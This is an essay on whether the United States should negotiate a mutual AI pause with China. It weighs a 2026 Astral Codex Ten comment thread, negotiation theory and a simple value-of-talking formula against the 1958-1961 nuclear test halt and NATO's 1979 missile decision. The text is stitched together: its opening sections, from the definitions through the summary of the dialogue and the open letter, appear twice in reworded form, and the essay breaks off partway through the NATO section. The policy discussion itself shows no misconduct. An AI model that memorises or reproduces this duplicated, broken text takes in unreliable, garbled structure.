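# Whether talking to a rival about an AI pause helps or only gives the rival cover

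## The dispute and the terms it uses

A mutual pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt or limit on the development of more capable AI that binds two rivals at once. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, which lead the field. Supporters mostly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control. Opponents answer that neither government has much reason to trust the other's promises, and that a country that stopped while its rival cheated would fall behind in a technology with large military and economic uses.

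A separate dispute is whether the United States should discuss a mutual pause with China even though no deal is near. Supporters argue that the discussion itself would set out the conditions under which both countries would stop. Opponents think it would do damage whether or not a deal followed, because China would steer it or because it would slow the side that cares about safety while the other side raced on.

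Readers stated both positions plainly in March 2026, in the comments under Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One reader wrote that a pause could work as a conditional redline, a limit announced in advance at which a country will stop if its rival stops too. The reader added that China had more reason to accept now than it would in two years, because it trailed in chips and chip-making. Another replied that China would start cheating sooner or later, and that even if the Americans caught it quickly, a ten-year lead might have shrunk to two years or to nothing. The first reader respected the worry but answered that the thread was about whether to discuss a mutual pause at all, and that a chance of cheating was no reason to avoid the conversation.

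Another reply objected to the conversation itself. Its writer argued that because the American system is open and the Chinese system is closed, Americans would have to assume that some of the people shaping their own side of the discussion were working for the Chinese Communist Party. The writer extended this suspicion to a significant part of those who warn about AI risk, offering a motive but no evidence, and concluded that it was probably better to block any negotiation on a pause.

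If the infiltration argument is right, talks would do harm before there was anything to sign. A government therefore could not avoid the harm by talking first and then declining to sign, as it could if a broken treaty were the only danger.

### Talking, agreeing and pausing

Much of the confusion comes from treating talking, agreeing and pausing as one act. Talking means that representatives of the two governments exchange proposals. Agreeing means that they settle on terms. Pausing means that laboratories stop or limit the training of stronger models. (Training is the process that produces a model. Running a finished one, which engineers call inference, could continue under the pause that Alexander's dialogue describes.) Governments can talk for years without agreeing on anything. They can also agree and then keep building in secret, and one commenter expected this to happen under a treaty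 with enough loopholes to let both sides defect. A country can also pause without talking to anyone, through a unilateral pause, in which one side stops whatever the other does. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if the other side also stops, or only if some stated event occurs.

The dialogue is about what happens when people lose track of these distinctions. A character called Supporter proposes that America start talking to China about a bilateral agreement, transparent and enforceable on both sides. Another, called Opponent, replies that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. Supporter tries again and suggests objections that a serious critic might raise: China might refuse, China might cheat, or a pause might forfeit the benefits of AI. Opponent keeps returning to a unilateral pause, which Supporter has not proposed. Supporter then quotes Pause AI, the biggest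 activist group in the area, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous advocate of a halt, who writes in his book that he does not want one country to stop alone and fall behind. Supporter also cites David Krueger, keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, whose sequence of conditional commitments has no step at which America stops alone.

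Several readers called the piece a straw man. Alexander replied that his impression was that about 80 percent of the anti-pause articles he had read followed the pattern. A stronger objection in the thread than the complaints about tone was that the best-known public calls for a pause do not explicitly ask for an international agreement. The open letter of 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act. The later Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. "All laboratories" includes Chinese ones, but an American campaign has most of its leverage over American firms, so a critic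 has some basis for reading these texts as a call for America to stop first.

Others in the thread turned this into an argument about talks. If America proposes a mutual pause and China refuses, America still has to choose between pausing alone and carrying on. The campaigners say they would carry on, or at least that they do not want to stop alone. But people who write that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI do not sound as if they would keep building it because China refused. This seems to me the respectable version of the complaint that Alexander mocked.

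## The dispute and the terms it uses

A mutual pause in artificial intelligence (AI) is a halt or limit on developing more capable AI that binds two rivals at the same time. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, which lead the field. Supporters mostly fear that developers will build systems they cannot control. Opponents answer that neither government has much reason to trust the other's promises, and that a country that stopped while its rival cheated would fall behind in a technology with large military and economic uses.

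A separate dispute is about the talks that would come before any agreement. Some people argue that the United States should discuss a mutual pause with China even though no deal is near, because the talks would set out the conditions on which both countries would stop. Others think the talks would do damage whether or not a deal followed, because China would steer them or because they would slow the side that cares about safety while the other side raced on.

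Readers argued both positions in March 2026 in the comments under Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One reader wrote that a pause could work as a conditional redline, a limit that a country announces in advance and at which it will stop if its rival stops too. The reader added that China had more reason to accept now than it would in two years, because it trailed in chips and chip-making. Another commenter answered that China would start cheating sooner or later, and that even if the Americans caught it quickly, a ten-year lead might have shrunk to two years or to nothing. The first reader respected the worry but replied that the thread was about whether to discuss a mutual pause at all, and that a chance of cheating was no reason to avoid the conversation.

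Another reply objected to the conversation itself. Its writer argued that because the American system is open and the Chinese system is closed, Americans would have to assume that some of the people shaping their own side of the discussion were working for the Chinese Communist Party. The writer also suspected a significant share of the people who warn about AI risk, offering a motive but no evidence, and concluded that the better strategy was probably to block any negotiation on a pause.

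If the infiltration argument is right, a government can't protect itself by talking first and then declining to sign, because the harm would come before there was anything to sign. It could do so if a broken treaty were the only danger.

### Talking, agreeing and pausing

Much of the confusion comes from treating talking, agreeing and pausing as one act. Talking means that representatives of the two governments exchange proposals. Agreeing means that they settle on terms. Pausing means that laboratories stop or limit the training of stronger models. (Training produces a model. Running a finished model, called inference, could continue under the pause that Alexander's dialogue describes.) Governments can talk for years and agree on nothing. They can also agree and then keep building in secret, and one commenter expected this to happen through a treaty with enough loopholes to let both sides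 defect. A unilateral pause requires no talks, because one country stops whatever the other does. A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if the other side also stops or some stated event occurs.

The dialogue is about what happens when people lose track of these distinctions. A character called Supporter proposes that America start talking to China about a bilateral agreement, transparent and enforceable on both sides. Another, called Opponent, replies that a unilateral pause would let China destroy America. Supporter tries again and suggests objections a serious critic might raise, such as that China might refuse or cheat, or that a pause might forfeit the benefits of AI. Each time, Opponent returns to a unilateral pause, which Supporter has not proposed. Supporter then quotes Pause AI, the biggest activist group in the area, which asks for an international pause under a treaty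 that China too must sign, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most famous advocate of a halt, who writes in his book that he does not want one country to stop alone and fall behind. Supporter also cites David Krueger, keynote speaker at a round of pause protests, whose sequence of conditional commitments has no step at which America stops by itself.

Several readers called the piece a straw man. Alexander replied with his impression that about 80 percent of the anti-pause articles he had read followed the pattern. A stronger objection in the thread than the complaints about tone is that the best-known public calls for a pause do not explicitly ask for an international agreement. The open letter of 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories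 could not do so quickly. The later Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. "All laboratories" includes Chinese ones, but an American campaign has most of its leverage over American firms, so critics have some basis for reading these texts as a call for America to stop first.

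Others in the thread turned this into an argument about talks. If America asks China for a mutual pause and China refuses, America still has to choose between pausing alone and carrying on. The campaigners deny that they want America to pause alone, but they also write that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, so they do not sound like people who would want America to keep building it if China refused. This is a more reasonable version of the complaint that Alexander mocked. Someone who expects failed talks to end with America pausing alone has a reason to oppose the talks, and will naturally express it as opposition to unilateral pauses.

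Some objections to talking with China about AI would apply to almost any agenda, not just a pause. In May 2026 the Trump administration planned talks with China on AI guardrails, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said were meant to find best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors. The news site Semafor reported the views of three senators. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former State Department officer, was not opposed but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported a dialogue about parameters. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said he would be very wary, because he doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

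### What talks might bring and what they might cost

Supporters of talks rely on three mechanisms. One is a framework prepared in advance. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the speaker called Supporter concedes that China might not agree to anything now, and suggests working on a preliminary framework for use after a "warning shot", an alarming AI incident short of catastrophe that makes both governments more amenable. Supporters argue that a pause takes a lot of tedious preparation, because someone has to define which training runs count, who may inspect which data centers, what event starts the pause and what would end it. After a frightening incident, governments may be willing to pause but have little time to settle these details. The weakness of this approach is that a definition written for this year's systems may not fit the systems that cause the alarm.

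Talks can also reveal a rival's fears and limits. Supporter says that Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about AI risk, "nothing super-strong", which is about as much as an outsider can learn from a speech. Negotiators can ask whether China would admit inspectors and what sort of incident would frighten it enough to stop, and even a flat refusal is informative. But the rival also learns from talks, as Blumenthal points out, and the side with more to hide or more worth stealing may come out worse.

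The remaining mechanism is a public statement of the conditions for stopping. In the passage that Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to "express willingness" to halt that no country would be at a disadvantage if it agreed. Each government justifies its haste partly by pointing to the other's. If one says publicly that it would stop on stated terms, the other can less easily claim that it has no choice.

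One argument against talks is that they give a rival cover. Cover is the time or reputation a state gains by appearing to negotiate, which protects it from pressure. During talks, a government can ask its critics for patience and call any new measure against it a provocation. The most important such measure here is export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China.

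Steering from inside is the commenter's fear that agents of influence would shape the American position. These are people who covertly promote a foreign state's aims in public or official debate, and they could do harm even if no treaty were in prospect.

A one-sided slowdown means that talks lead one side to hold back while the other does not. It can happen without spying or betrayal. An administration might delay a large project to avoid spoiling a summit, or a company might put off a training run because it expected new rules. Opponents of talks assume that America would be the side to hesitate. That is plausible for a country with a free press and a vocal safety movement, but it is an assumption about American behavior that can be checked.

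### Cheap talk and costly signals

All of the hoped-for gains depend on rivals being able to learn something from what they tell each other, and there is an old reason to doubt that they can. Their statements may be cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind nobody. A government that plans to keep building in secret while its rival stops will promise to honor a mutual pause, just as a sincere government would, so the promise does not help anyone tell the two apart. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025), a study of wartime negotiations, describes how this view came to dominate research on conflict. States have an incentive to overstate their strength and resolve, since a successful bluff earns a better bargain, and what they say is hard to verify and easy to take back.

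The alternative to cheap talk is a costly signal, an act that would harm a side too much to be worthwhile if it were insincere. One example would be opening data centers to foreign inspectors before any treaty required it. Inspection would take some privacy from a government with nothing to hide, but it could expose a secret program. On a strict reading, neither side would learn much from talks about a pause until one of them took a step like this.

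The strict reading has exceptions. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) models a crisis in which two states bargain over two issues at once. Costless signals of resolve achieve little when only one issue is in dispute, but with two they can dramatically change a rival's beliefs and actions, and sometimes they convey information with certainty. Washington and Beijing have many open issues, including trade and chips, so cheap talk between them may achieve more than the simplest theory predicts. However, the signals in Trager's model are threats, so the result may not apply to a promise to stop if the other side stops.

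Proposing talks can also hurt the side that proposes them. Min draws on Oriana Skylar Mastro's work on when states at war agree to talk. Mastro uses the phrase "adverse inference of weakness" for the danger that the enemy will read an interest in talks as a sign of flagging resolve and press harder. When Fidel Castro sent President Lyndon Johnson a private message in 1964 hoping for negotiations, he added that Johnson should not mistake his conciliatory attitude for weakness. An American offer to discuss a pause might persuade Beijing that the Americans had lost confidence in their lead or in their ability to control their own systems. By the logic of signaling, that risk makes the offer better evidence of sincerity than one that carries no risk of looking weak.

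### Negotiating for the side effects

*How Nations Negotiate* (1964), by Fred Iklé, is the fullest early treatment of talks that aim at something other than a deal. Iklé was an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He defines negotiation as parties putting forward explicit proposals "ostensibly" to reach agreement, which allows for parties who want something else. Jeong calls this definition a classic in *International Negotiation*.

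Iklé's book distinguishes five purposes of negotiation, according to the summary in *Negotiation in International Relations* (García Iragorri, 2003). States negotiate to extend an existing arrangement, to normalize relations after a conflict, to redistribute something in their own favor, or to create new obligations, as a mutual pause would. The fifth purpose is to gain what Iklé called side effects, which come from the talks themselves rather than from an agreement: keeping up contact, substituting for violent action, gathering intelligence, deceiving the opponent, making propaganda, and impressing third parties. Most governments have a mixture of purposes, and two governments in the same talks may have different ones.

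Cover is a side effect of talks in Iklé's sense, but so are information about the rival's limits and a public statement of conditions that shifts opinion abroad. Even a framework kept for an emergency is, until it is used, a product of talks that reached no agreement. Both camps in the dispute over a pause are arguing about side effects, and they disagree about who would benefit from them. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* describes one that is open to either party: talks can show the public at home and elsewhere that a government is interested in a peaceful solution even if the other side is not.

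Iklé had also described one way talks can wear down an honest negotiator. In *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, Iklé and Leites (1961) start from a government's "Minimum Disposition", the least favorable terms it thinks it would still prefer to no agreement. In their example, two sides, Blue and Red, are negotiating a disarmament treaty, and only the number of inspections is at issue. Blue wants many inspections and would refuse fewer than 12 or 13. It guesses that Red, which wants few, would accept at most somewhere between 18 and 21. If Blue asks for 23 and later comes down to 21, it has made a sham concession, because it has given up nothing it thought it could get.

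Talks become a problem when one side defends the status quo, because its opening position is also its minimum. It can make a concession only by accepting terms it had considered unacceptable. As the talks drag on, people come to remember its minimum as just an opening bid. Negotiators widely believe that opening bids should move, so that side comes under growing pressure to concede. Third parties may speed up this process.

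If Washington entered talks insisting that it would stop only under a verified mutual pause, that condition might look like stubbornness after a year of meetings, and a partial American gesture might look like the reasonable next step. This could happen without anyone lying or taking Beijing's money. It is a better argument against talks than the one in the comment thread, although Iklé and Leites offered it as part of a model and did not test it. They also described a defense, "burning bridges", in which a leader publicly stakes his prestige on certain terms to make them harder to erode. A public statement of the conditions for stopping could serve that purpose in addition to the one its advocates have in mind.

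Later research mostly adds an account of when to expect bad faith. Min says that many writers after Iklé observed that states negotiate insincerely, but few explained when. He calls a negotiation sincere if the parties want an agreement and insincere if at least one of them uses the talks for something else, typically to buy time or deflect blame. His data cover 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Of 189 efforts at negotiation in those wars, 49 directly ended the fighting. The other 140 were not necessarily shams, since talks can fail even when everyone wants them to succeed. The same country can also be sincere in one negotiation and insincere in another. According to Min, Poland and Soviet Russia negotiated in earnest in July 1919, but when they met again in Minsk thirteen months later, each made demands it expected the other to reject, because both were waiting to see how the battle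 for Warsaw turned out.

In his theory, the sincerity of talks depends mainly on two conditions. The first is outside pressure to negotiate. When there is little pressure, asking for talks looks weak, so states seldom ask unless they mean it. Under strong pressure, negotiating looks like a courtesy to the international community instead, so insincere states also take part. The second condition is how clearly the fighting has shown who will win. Insincere talks are most likely when outside pressure is strong and the contest is still undecided. If this carries over to AI, it is a problem for supporters of talks, because the more the rest of the world urges Washington and Beijing to talk, the less either can conclude from the other's willingness to do so.

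Min's evidence on the effects of failed talks is also mixed for both camps. Fighting tends to slacken during negotiations, and after failed ones the war shifts, on average, in favor of the state that was attacked, so states do use the time. In the Falklands War of 1982, negotiations gave Britain, a democracy, time to send reinforcements across the Atlantic while mediators carried proposals back and forth, and the talks did not slow it down.

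In the early 1970s, several European members of NATO wanted to cut their conventional forces. The United States, which would have had to make up the difference, proposed negotiating reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead. According to Min, both superpowers encouraged the talks while intending to let them stall, and the allies largely kept up their military spending throughout. The talks gave governments cover to keep forces they might otherwise have cut without getting anything in return.

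### A simple model of the value of talking

A small calculation helps to show where the two camps part. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

Value of talking = pB + I − sL − c

Here p is how much talking raises the chance of a working agreement, and B is the value of such an agreement. A treaty that both sides secretly break does not count as working. I is the value of the information gained. The chance that talks produce a one-sided slowdown is s, and L is the loss if they do. The direct drawback of talking, including any appearance of weakness, is c. B is 100, which fixes the scale, and I and c are each 1.

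| p | s | L | Value of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 30 | +2 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 30 | −1 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 30 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 | −5 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 30 | +5 |

In the first row, talks are worth having even though they have only a 5 percent chance of leading to a working agreement. In the second, the chance of a one-sided slowdown is twice as high, and the same talks do harm. The break-even point is s = 5/30, or about 17 percent. More pessimism about China, such as cutting p from 5 percent to 2 percent, also turns the result negative. Seeing defeat as worse has a similar effect. The commenter who feared cheating thought defeat would mean Chinese domination forever, and someone who sets L as high as B will reject the talks unless s is below 5 percent.

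The formula has no separate terms for cover and steering. A rival that gains time from talks does damage mainly through what the other side doesn't do in that time, such as start a training run or impose a new export control. An agent of influence does damage by persuading people to hold back or to accept a bad treaty. Both objections are claims that s is large, except for the bad treaty and gains in reputation, which fit better under c.

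Two people could therefore agree about China's intentions and the odds of a deal but still disagree about whether to talk, because one puts s at 10 percent and the other at 20. The value of s depends more on what American officials and companies do during the talks than on what Beijing does. If they keep building and leave export controls in place until there is an agreement to sign, s stays close to zero, and even a slim chance of agreement can justify the meetings. If they treat the meetings as a reason to wait, the opponents of talks are right, even if everyone on the American side is loyal.

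## The nuclear test halt of 1958 to 1961, a pause kept while talks went on

From November 1958 through August 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded no nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a treaty to ban tests. They had not agreed on one by September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that it had prepared during the talks. The United States was not ready to match it. The episode is the strongest historical evidence that talks can lead to a one-sided slowdown. But two years later the same governments signed a narrower test ban, so supporters of talks can cite the case too.

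### A network on paper and a halt without a treaty

By 1958 people in many countries were frightened of fallout, the radioactive dust from nuclear explosions in the open air. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the others did. It gave up little by making this offer. As the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Test Ban Talks* (1958), the Soviet Union had just finished an extensive series of tests, and the Americans and British had already published the schedule for theirs.

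President Dwight Eisenhower and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev to let scientists first study whether anyone could police a test ban. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for the CIA, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

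The experts designed a worldwide network of listening stations. The N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, written at the time, gives 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships, spaced 1,000 to more than 3,500 kilometers apart. The posts would sample the air for debris and record sound waves, earth tremors and radio signals. According to Burr and Montford, the experts expected the network to detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They were vague about who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide to send inspectors to a suspicious site, both awkward matters.

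On August 22, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The pause was thus tied to the talks from the outset. All three nuclear powers hurried through last tests in September and October. The Americans stopped on October 30, and the negotiators met in Geneva the next day. The Soviet Union fired its last shot on November 3, and the halt held after that. Eisenhower complained about the late Soviet testing in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

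The commitments behind the halt soon weakened. The one-year term ran out, and in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* of December 29, 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing. He promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that laboratory weapons research would continue. France, which had made no commitment to stop, began testing in 1960. According to *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a congressional text of 1963, Moscow warned that continued French tests might lead it to resume. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it therefore ended an informal halt from which the United States had already released itself, and broke no treaty.

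The negotiators came close to a deal. In the spring of 1960 they agreed on the outline of a ban on all but small underground tests, with a temporary halt on the small ones. They left the number of inspections and the length of that halt for a summit in Paris. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the two sides lost their chance to finish the agreement.

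### What each side prepared

The best American estimate of the Soviet preparations comes from a meeting of senior officials on November 22, 1961, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Herbert Scoville, who had written the account of the Geneva conference, told them that the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring of 1961 but had probably not begun the heavy build-up in the far north until July. Design work had continued since 1958.

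Russian accounts put the political decision in the summer. A translated history on the nuclear industry site PRoAtom dates the final decision to July 1961, when the leaders of a weapons laboratory reported to Khrushchev on a possible 100-megaton bomb. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a meeting on July 10 at which Khrushchev told the physicist Andrei Sakharov to build the bomb in time for a test series due to start in September. A July decision is consistent with earlier preparations if officials began moving equipment before Khrushchev finally committed himself. Time's *The Atom* reported in November 1961 that most experts thought the series had taken at least a year to prepare. About five months of physical preparation is the safer estimate, and the Soviet delegation was negotiating in Geneva throughout. The design work is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the American laboratories were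 doing it too.

The series included 45 shots in 65 days, 14 of them larger than a megaton (a million tons of TNT), according to an American count in the foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*. On October 30, over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, a bomber dropped the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) compares the bomb's size to that of a small school bus. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the usual figure for its explosive force, 50 megatons, while the foreword to Ogle gives 63.

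William Ogle helped run the American tests, and his history is the fullest account of how far the country's readiness to test declined during the halt. The Americans disbanded their overseas test organization and essentially dismantled its Pacific site. In January 1960 they stopped planning for atmospheric and underwater weapons tests. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, had become convinced that it would never again be allowed to test in the atmosphere. Readiness was better in Nevada, where the AEC had built eight or ten underground sites and most of the experienced test staff had stayed. The congressional text of 1963 cites testimony that the laboratories had increased their staffs during the halt.

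In the last months before the Soviet Union resumed testing, the talks held back American preparations to test. On May 25, 1961, General Austin Betts, who directed the AEC's weapons work, warned that preparations, if they became known, might suggest that the United States was not negotiating in good faith at Geneva. A week later the AEC's general manager allowed limited work but told his staff to involve as few people as possible. Officials charged some of the digging to Vela Uniform, a research program on detecting underground tests. Norris Bradbury, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had called the program a "convenient umbrella". At the end of July, Betts's instructions were still to do nothing that the press could pick up. By the end of August, the AEC had not authorized drilling any vertical test holes and was still planning its purchase of special cable, which soon ran short.

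So the United States also prepared in secret, but on a much smaller scale and partly to protect the talks. The talks probably did not need this protection. Reporters toured the Nevada site on July 8 and published stories about tunnels for nuclear tests, and the Geneva meetings continued. Norman Ramsey, a physicist on the AEC's advisory committee, argued that month that the United States could dig its holes openly without hampering the negotiations.

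The Americans also had good reason to doubt that a treaty was near. In October 1960 Khrushchev told the Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, that suspending tests was becoming less important, according to Menzies's *Statement by the Prime Minister*. In April 1961 the American delegation cabled that the Soviets would not budge on even the smallest point. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on those weeks shows that John McCloy, President John Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded that the Soviets meant to avoid a prompt agreement. Although the talks had given Washington the warning it needed, it kept negotiating as before. On August 28, the 
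day the American ambassador made two more proposals in Geneva, the Soviet Union warned aircraft to keep out of an area over Siberia.

### How much the lost time cost

Betts received authority for open preparations on August 31, and the Americans fired their first underground shot fifteen days later, on September 15. That was quick, but the test was small and had poor instruments. Large tests had to take place in the atmosphere, and the Americans did not resume those until the spring of 1962. In the autumn of 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said they should have asked for authority to prepare six or eight months earlier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

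Some of the eight-month delay was Kennedy's choice, so it would be unfair to blame all of it on the Geneva talks. In early September the AEC's general manager estimated that large tests overseas would take at least three months to prepare. Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that Kennedy approved preparations for a series of 27 atmospheric tests only on December 1, and even then kept the final decision open. He disliked fallout and came round to testing slowly.

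The delay's military harm is harder to establish, because many of the people describing it wanted more tests. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote to Kennedy on November 29 that the Soviet advances could bring drastic and possibly decisive changes unless the United States made progress too. Kennedy's security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "Spell this out" beside the sentence. A week earlier, Seaborg had told colleagues that he would be willing to freeze both countries' weapons technology. He worried most that the Soviet Union might use the early years of a treaty to prepare another series of tests.

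The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, looked at the balance again in August 1963. According to the Office of the Historian's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they found the Soviet Union ahead in very large bombs, which they had not considered important, but still judged the United States clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war. The United States did suffer a one-sided slowdown, then, but it kept its overall lead.

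### What the talks made possible

Both sides learned a good deal about detecting tests, some of it embarrassing. American underground tests in October 1958 seemed to show that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. When Washington announced this in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called it a diversion. Soviet scientists correctly disputed the numbers. Burr and Montford explain that an Air Force office had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, but the work was so secret that the Americans took several years to find the mistake.

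By March 1962 American and British specialists could say fairly precisely what an inspection treaty would add. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) gives their conclusions. Western stations already detected about 125 shallow tremors a year inside the Soviet Union. The proposed Geneva network would detect about 1,000, but it could not be ready much before 1965. The better instruments would detect smaller explosions but would also give governments many more tremors to explain.

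The two sides moved closer on the number of inspections but did not agree. The Americans had once wanted 20 a year, later treated 8 to 10 as enough, and under Kennedy were willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept 2 or 3. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered that his country was "in a relatively weak position". His refusal to allow more was therefore poor evidence that he planned to cheat, since a weak country that meant to honor a ban would also want to hide its weakness.

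The three governments ended the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In a speech at American University on June 10, 1963, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, but he said this declaration was no substitute for a binding treaty. Negotiators met in Moscow the next month. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that they agreed on a text after only 12 days because a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the sea needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

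The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, but they had not forgotten 1961. They asked for four safeguards:

- an active program of underground tests
- modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of detecting violations

Their most serious reservation was that a "euphoria" might make America and its allies less willing to pay for their defense. The safeguards were a remedy for the kind of drift Ogle describes. The Chiefs were still reporting on them in 1977, when they found readiness to test adequate but the laboratories only marginally adequate, according to a US Department of Defense history.

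### Whether the treaty needed the talks, or the halt

The idea behind the treaty was more than four years old when the governments signed it. John McCone, the AEC's chairman under Eisenhower, had been pressing for an atmospheric ban since early 1959. In April of that year, Eisenhower and Macmillan proposed one to Khrushchev, who refused. Kennedy and Macmillan offered an atmospheric ban again on September 3, 1961, two days after the Soviet resumption, and said existing means of detection could police it. Khrushchev did not accept a limited ban until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had given him another reason to sign.

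The treaty probably needed the talks of 1958 and 1959, though a skeptic can conclude that four years of meetings added little and that fear produced the agreement. Fear alone would not have shown negotiators which tests to ban. The first months of talks had shown that Moscow would resist inspectors and that only underground tests seriously required them, and the limited proposal came out of that deadlock. When both leaders finally wanted an agreement, they had a tested proposal ready, which is how a framework prepared before a "warning shot" is supposed to work. The case that the treaty needed the later sessions is weaker.

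There is less reason to think that the treaty needed the halt. The Geneva conference resumed in November 1961, and Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests by the two sides in 1961 and 1962. Talking without a pause did not slow American testing, and the governments still reached the treaty at the end of this period.

Most of the damage in 1961 came from pausing without a treaty. The overseas test organization would have decayed during a long halt even without talks, and no inspector was in a position to notice Soviet preparations. The talks themselves did less harm, which came when American officials kept their own preparations quiet for fear of looking insincere. Judging by Betts's warning, this lasted about three months, or longer if McNamara was right about when the work should have started. In the simple model of the value of talking, American officials' own choices raised the chance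 of a one-sided slowdown.

An opponent of talks could fairly reply that Eisenhower offered the halt to make the negotiations easier, and that once they had begun, each new president and each new proposal became a reason to wait a little longer. Governments that talk about stopping will feel pressure to stop while they talk. This danger is real, but it comes from how they conduct the talks. After testing resumed, the Americans resisted that pressure without leaving Geneva. In November 1961, Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that the United States would not accept another unpoliced moratorium during negotiations.

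### Why a training run is harder to watch than a bomb

The first difference between a nuclear test halt and an AI pause is how easily other countries can detect a violation. An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris that other countries can collect. Scoville reports that ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometers apart could pick up a one-kiloton burst within 5 to 20 days. A training run takes place inside a data center and sends no debris across a border. Outsiders may be able to see the building and estimate its electricity use, but running finished models for customers requires the same kind of building and also uses a great deal of electricity. The 1963 treaty succeeded by banning only the tests that each side could detect from its own territory, and AI training has no obvious equivalent of the atmospheric test.

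Preparations would be even harder to police. In November 1961 American officials considered what they could add to a test ban to prevent another secret build-up, and could think of nothing. Early in 1962 Kennedy said he would demand inspection against preparations too, according to Time's *The Atom*, but the treaty he signed did not provide for it. In AI, preparing for a forbidden training run would largely mean buying chips, gathering data and hiring engineers, which companies do anyway.

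Violating an AI pause could also matter more than violating a test halt. After a bomb test, a government still has to turn what it learned into weapons and build them in numbers, while a successful training run produces a model that its owner can copy and use at once. The Joint Chiefs could accept the 1963 treaty partly because they thought secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the military balance. Governments considering an AI pause could not safely assume the same about a secret training run.

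## NATO's missile decision of 1979, an offer to negotiate tied to a threat

On December 12, 1979, NATO decided to deploy 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe and offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such missiles. If the talks went well, NATO might deploy fewer of them, or none. Under this "dual-track" decision, NATO openly kept preparing its missiles during the talks, which avoided the mistake American officials had made before the Soviet tests of 1961. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy their missiles of this type.

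The immediate cause was the SS-20, a missile the Soviet Union began to deploy in 1976. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020), the missile carried three warheads, was mobile and easy to hide, and could reach any point in Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had nothing like it in Europe and relied on missiles in the United States. West German leaders in particular doubted that an American president would fire those over a limited attack on Europe, since the Soviets could respond by striking American cities.

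### What made the threat believable

NATO's decision was a conditional redline in reverse, because the alliance announced what it would do if its rival did not stop. As in the version proposed for AI, the rival knew in advance what would follow from its choice. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) specified 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 slower cruise missiles. It wanted equal limits for both sides and adequate verification, and it promised to review its needs in light of concrete results. The communiqué gave no date, but *NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (German History in Documents and Images, 1979) notes that deployment was planned to start in 1983, so Moscow had four years' notice.

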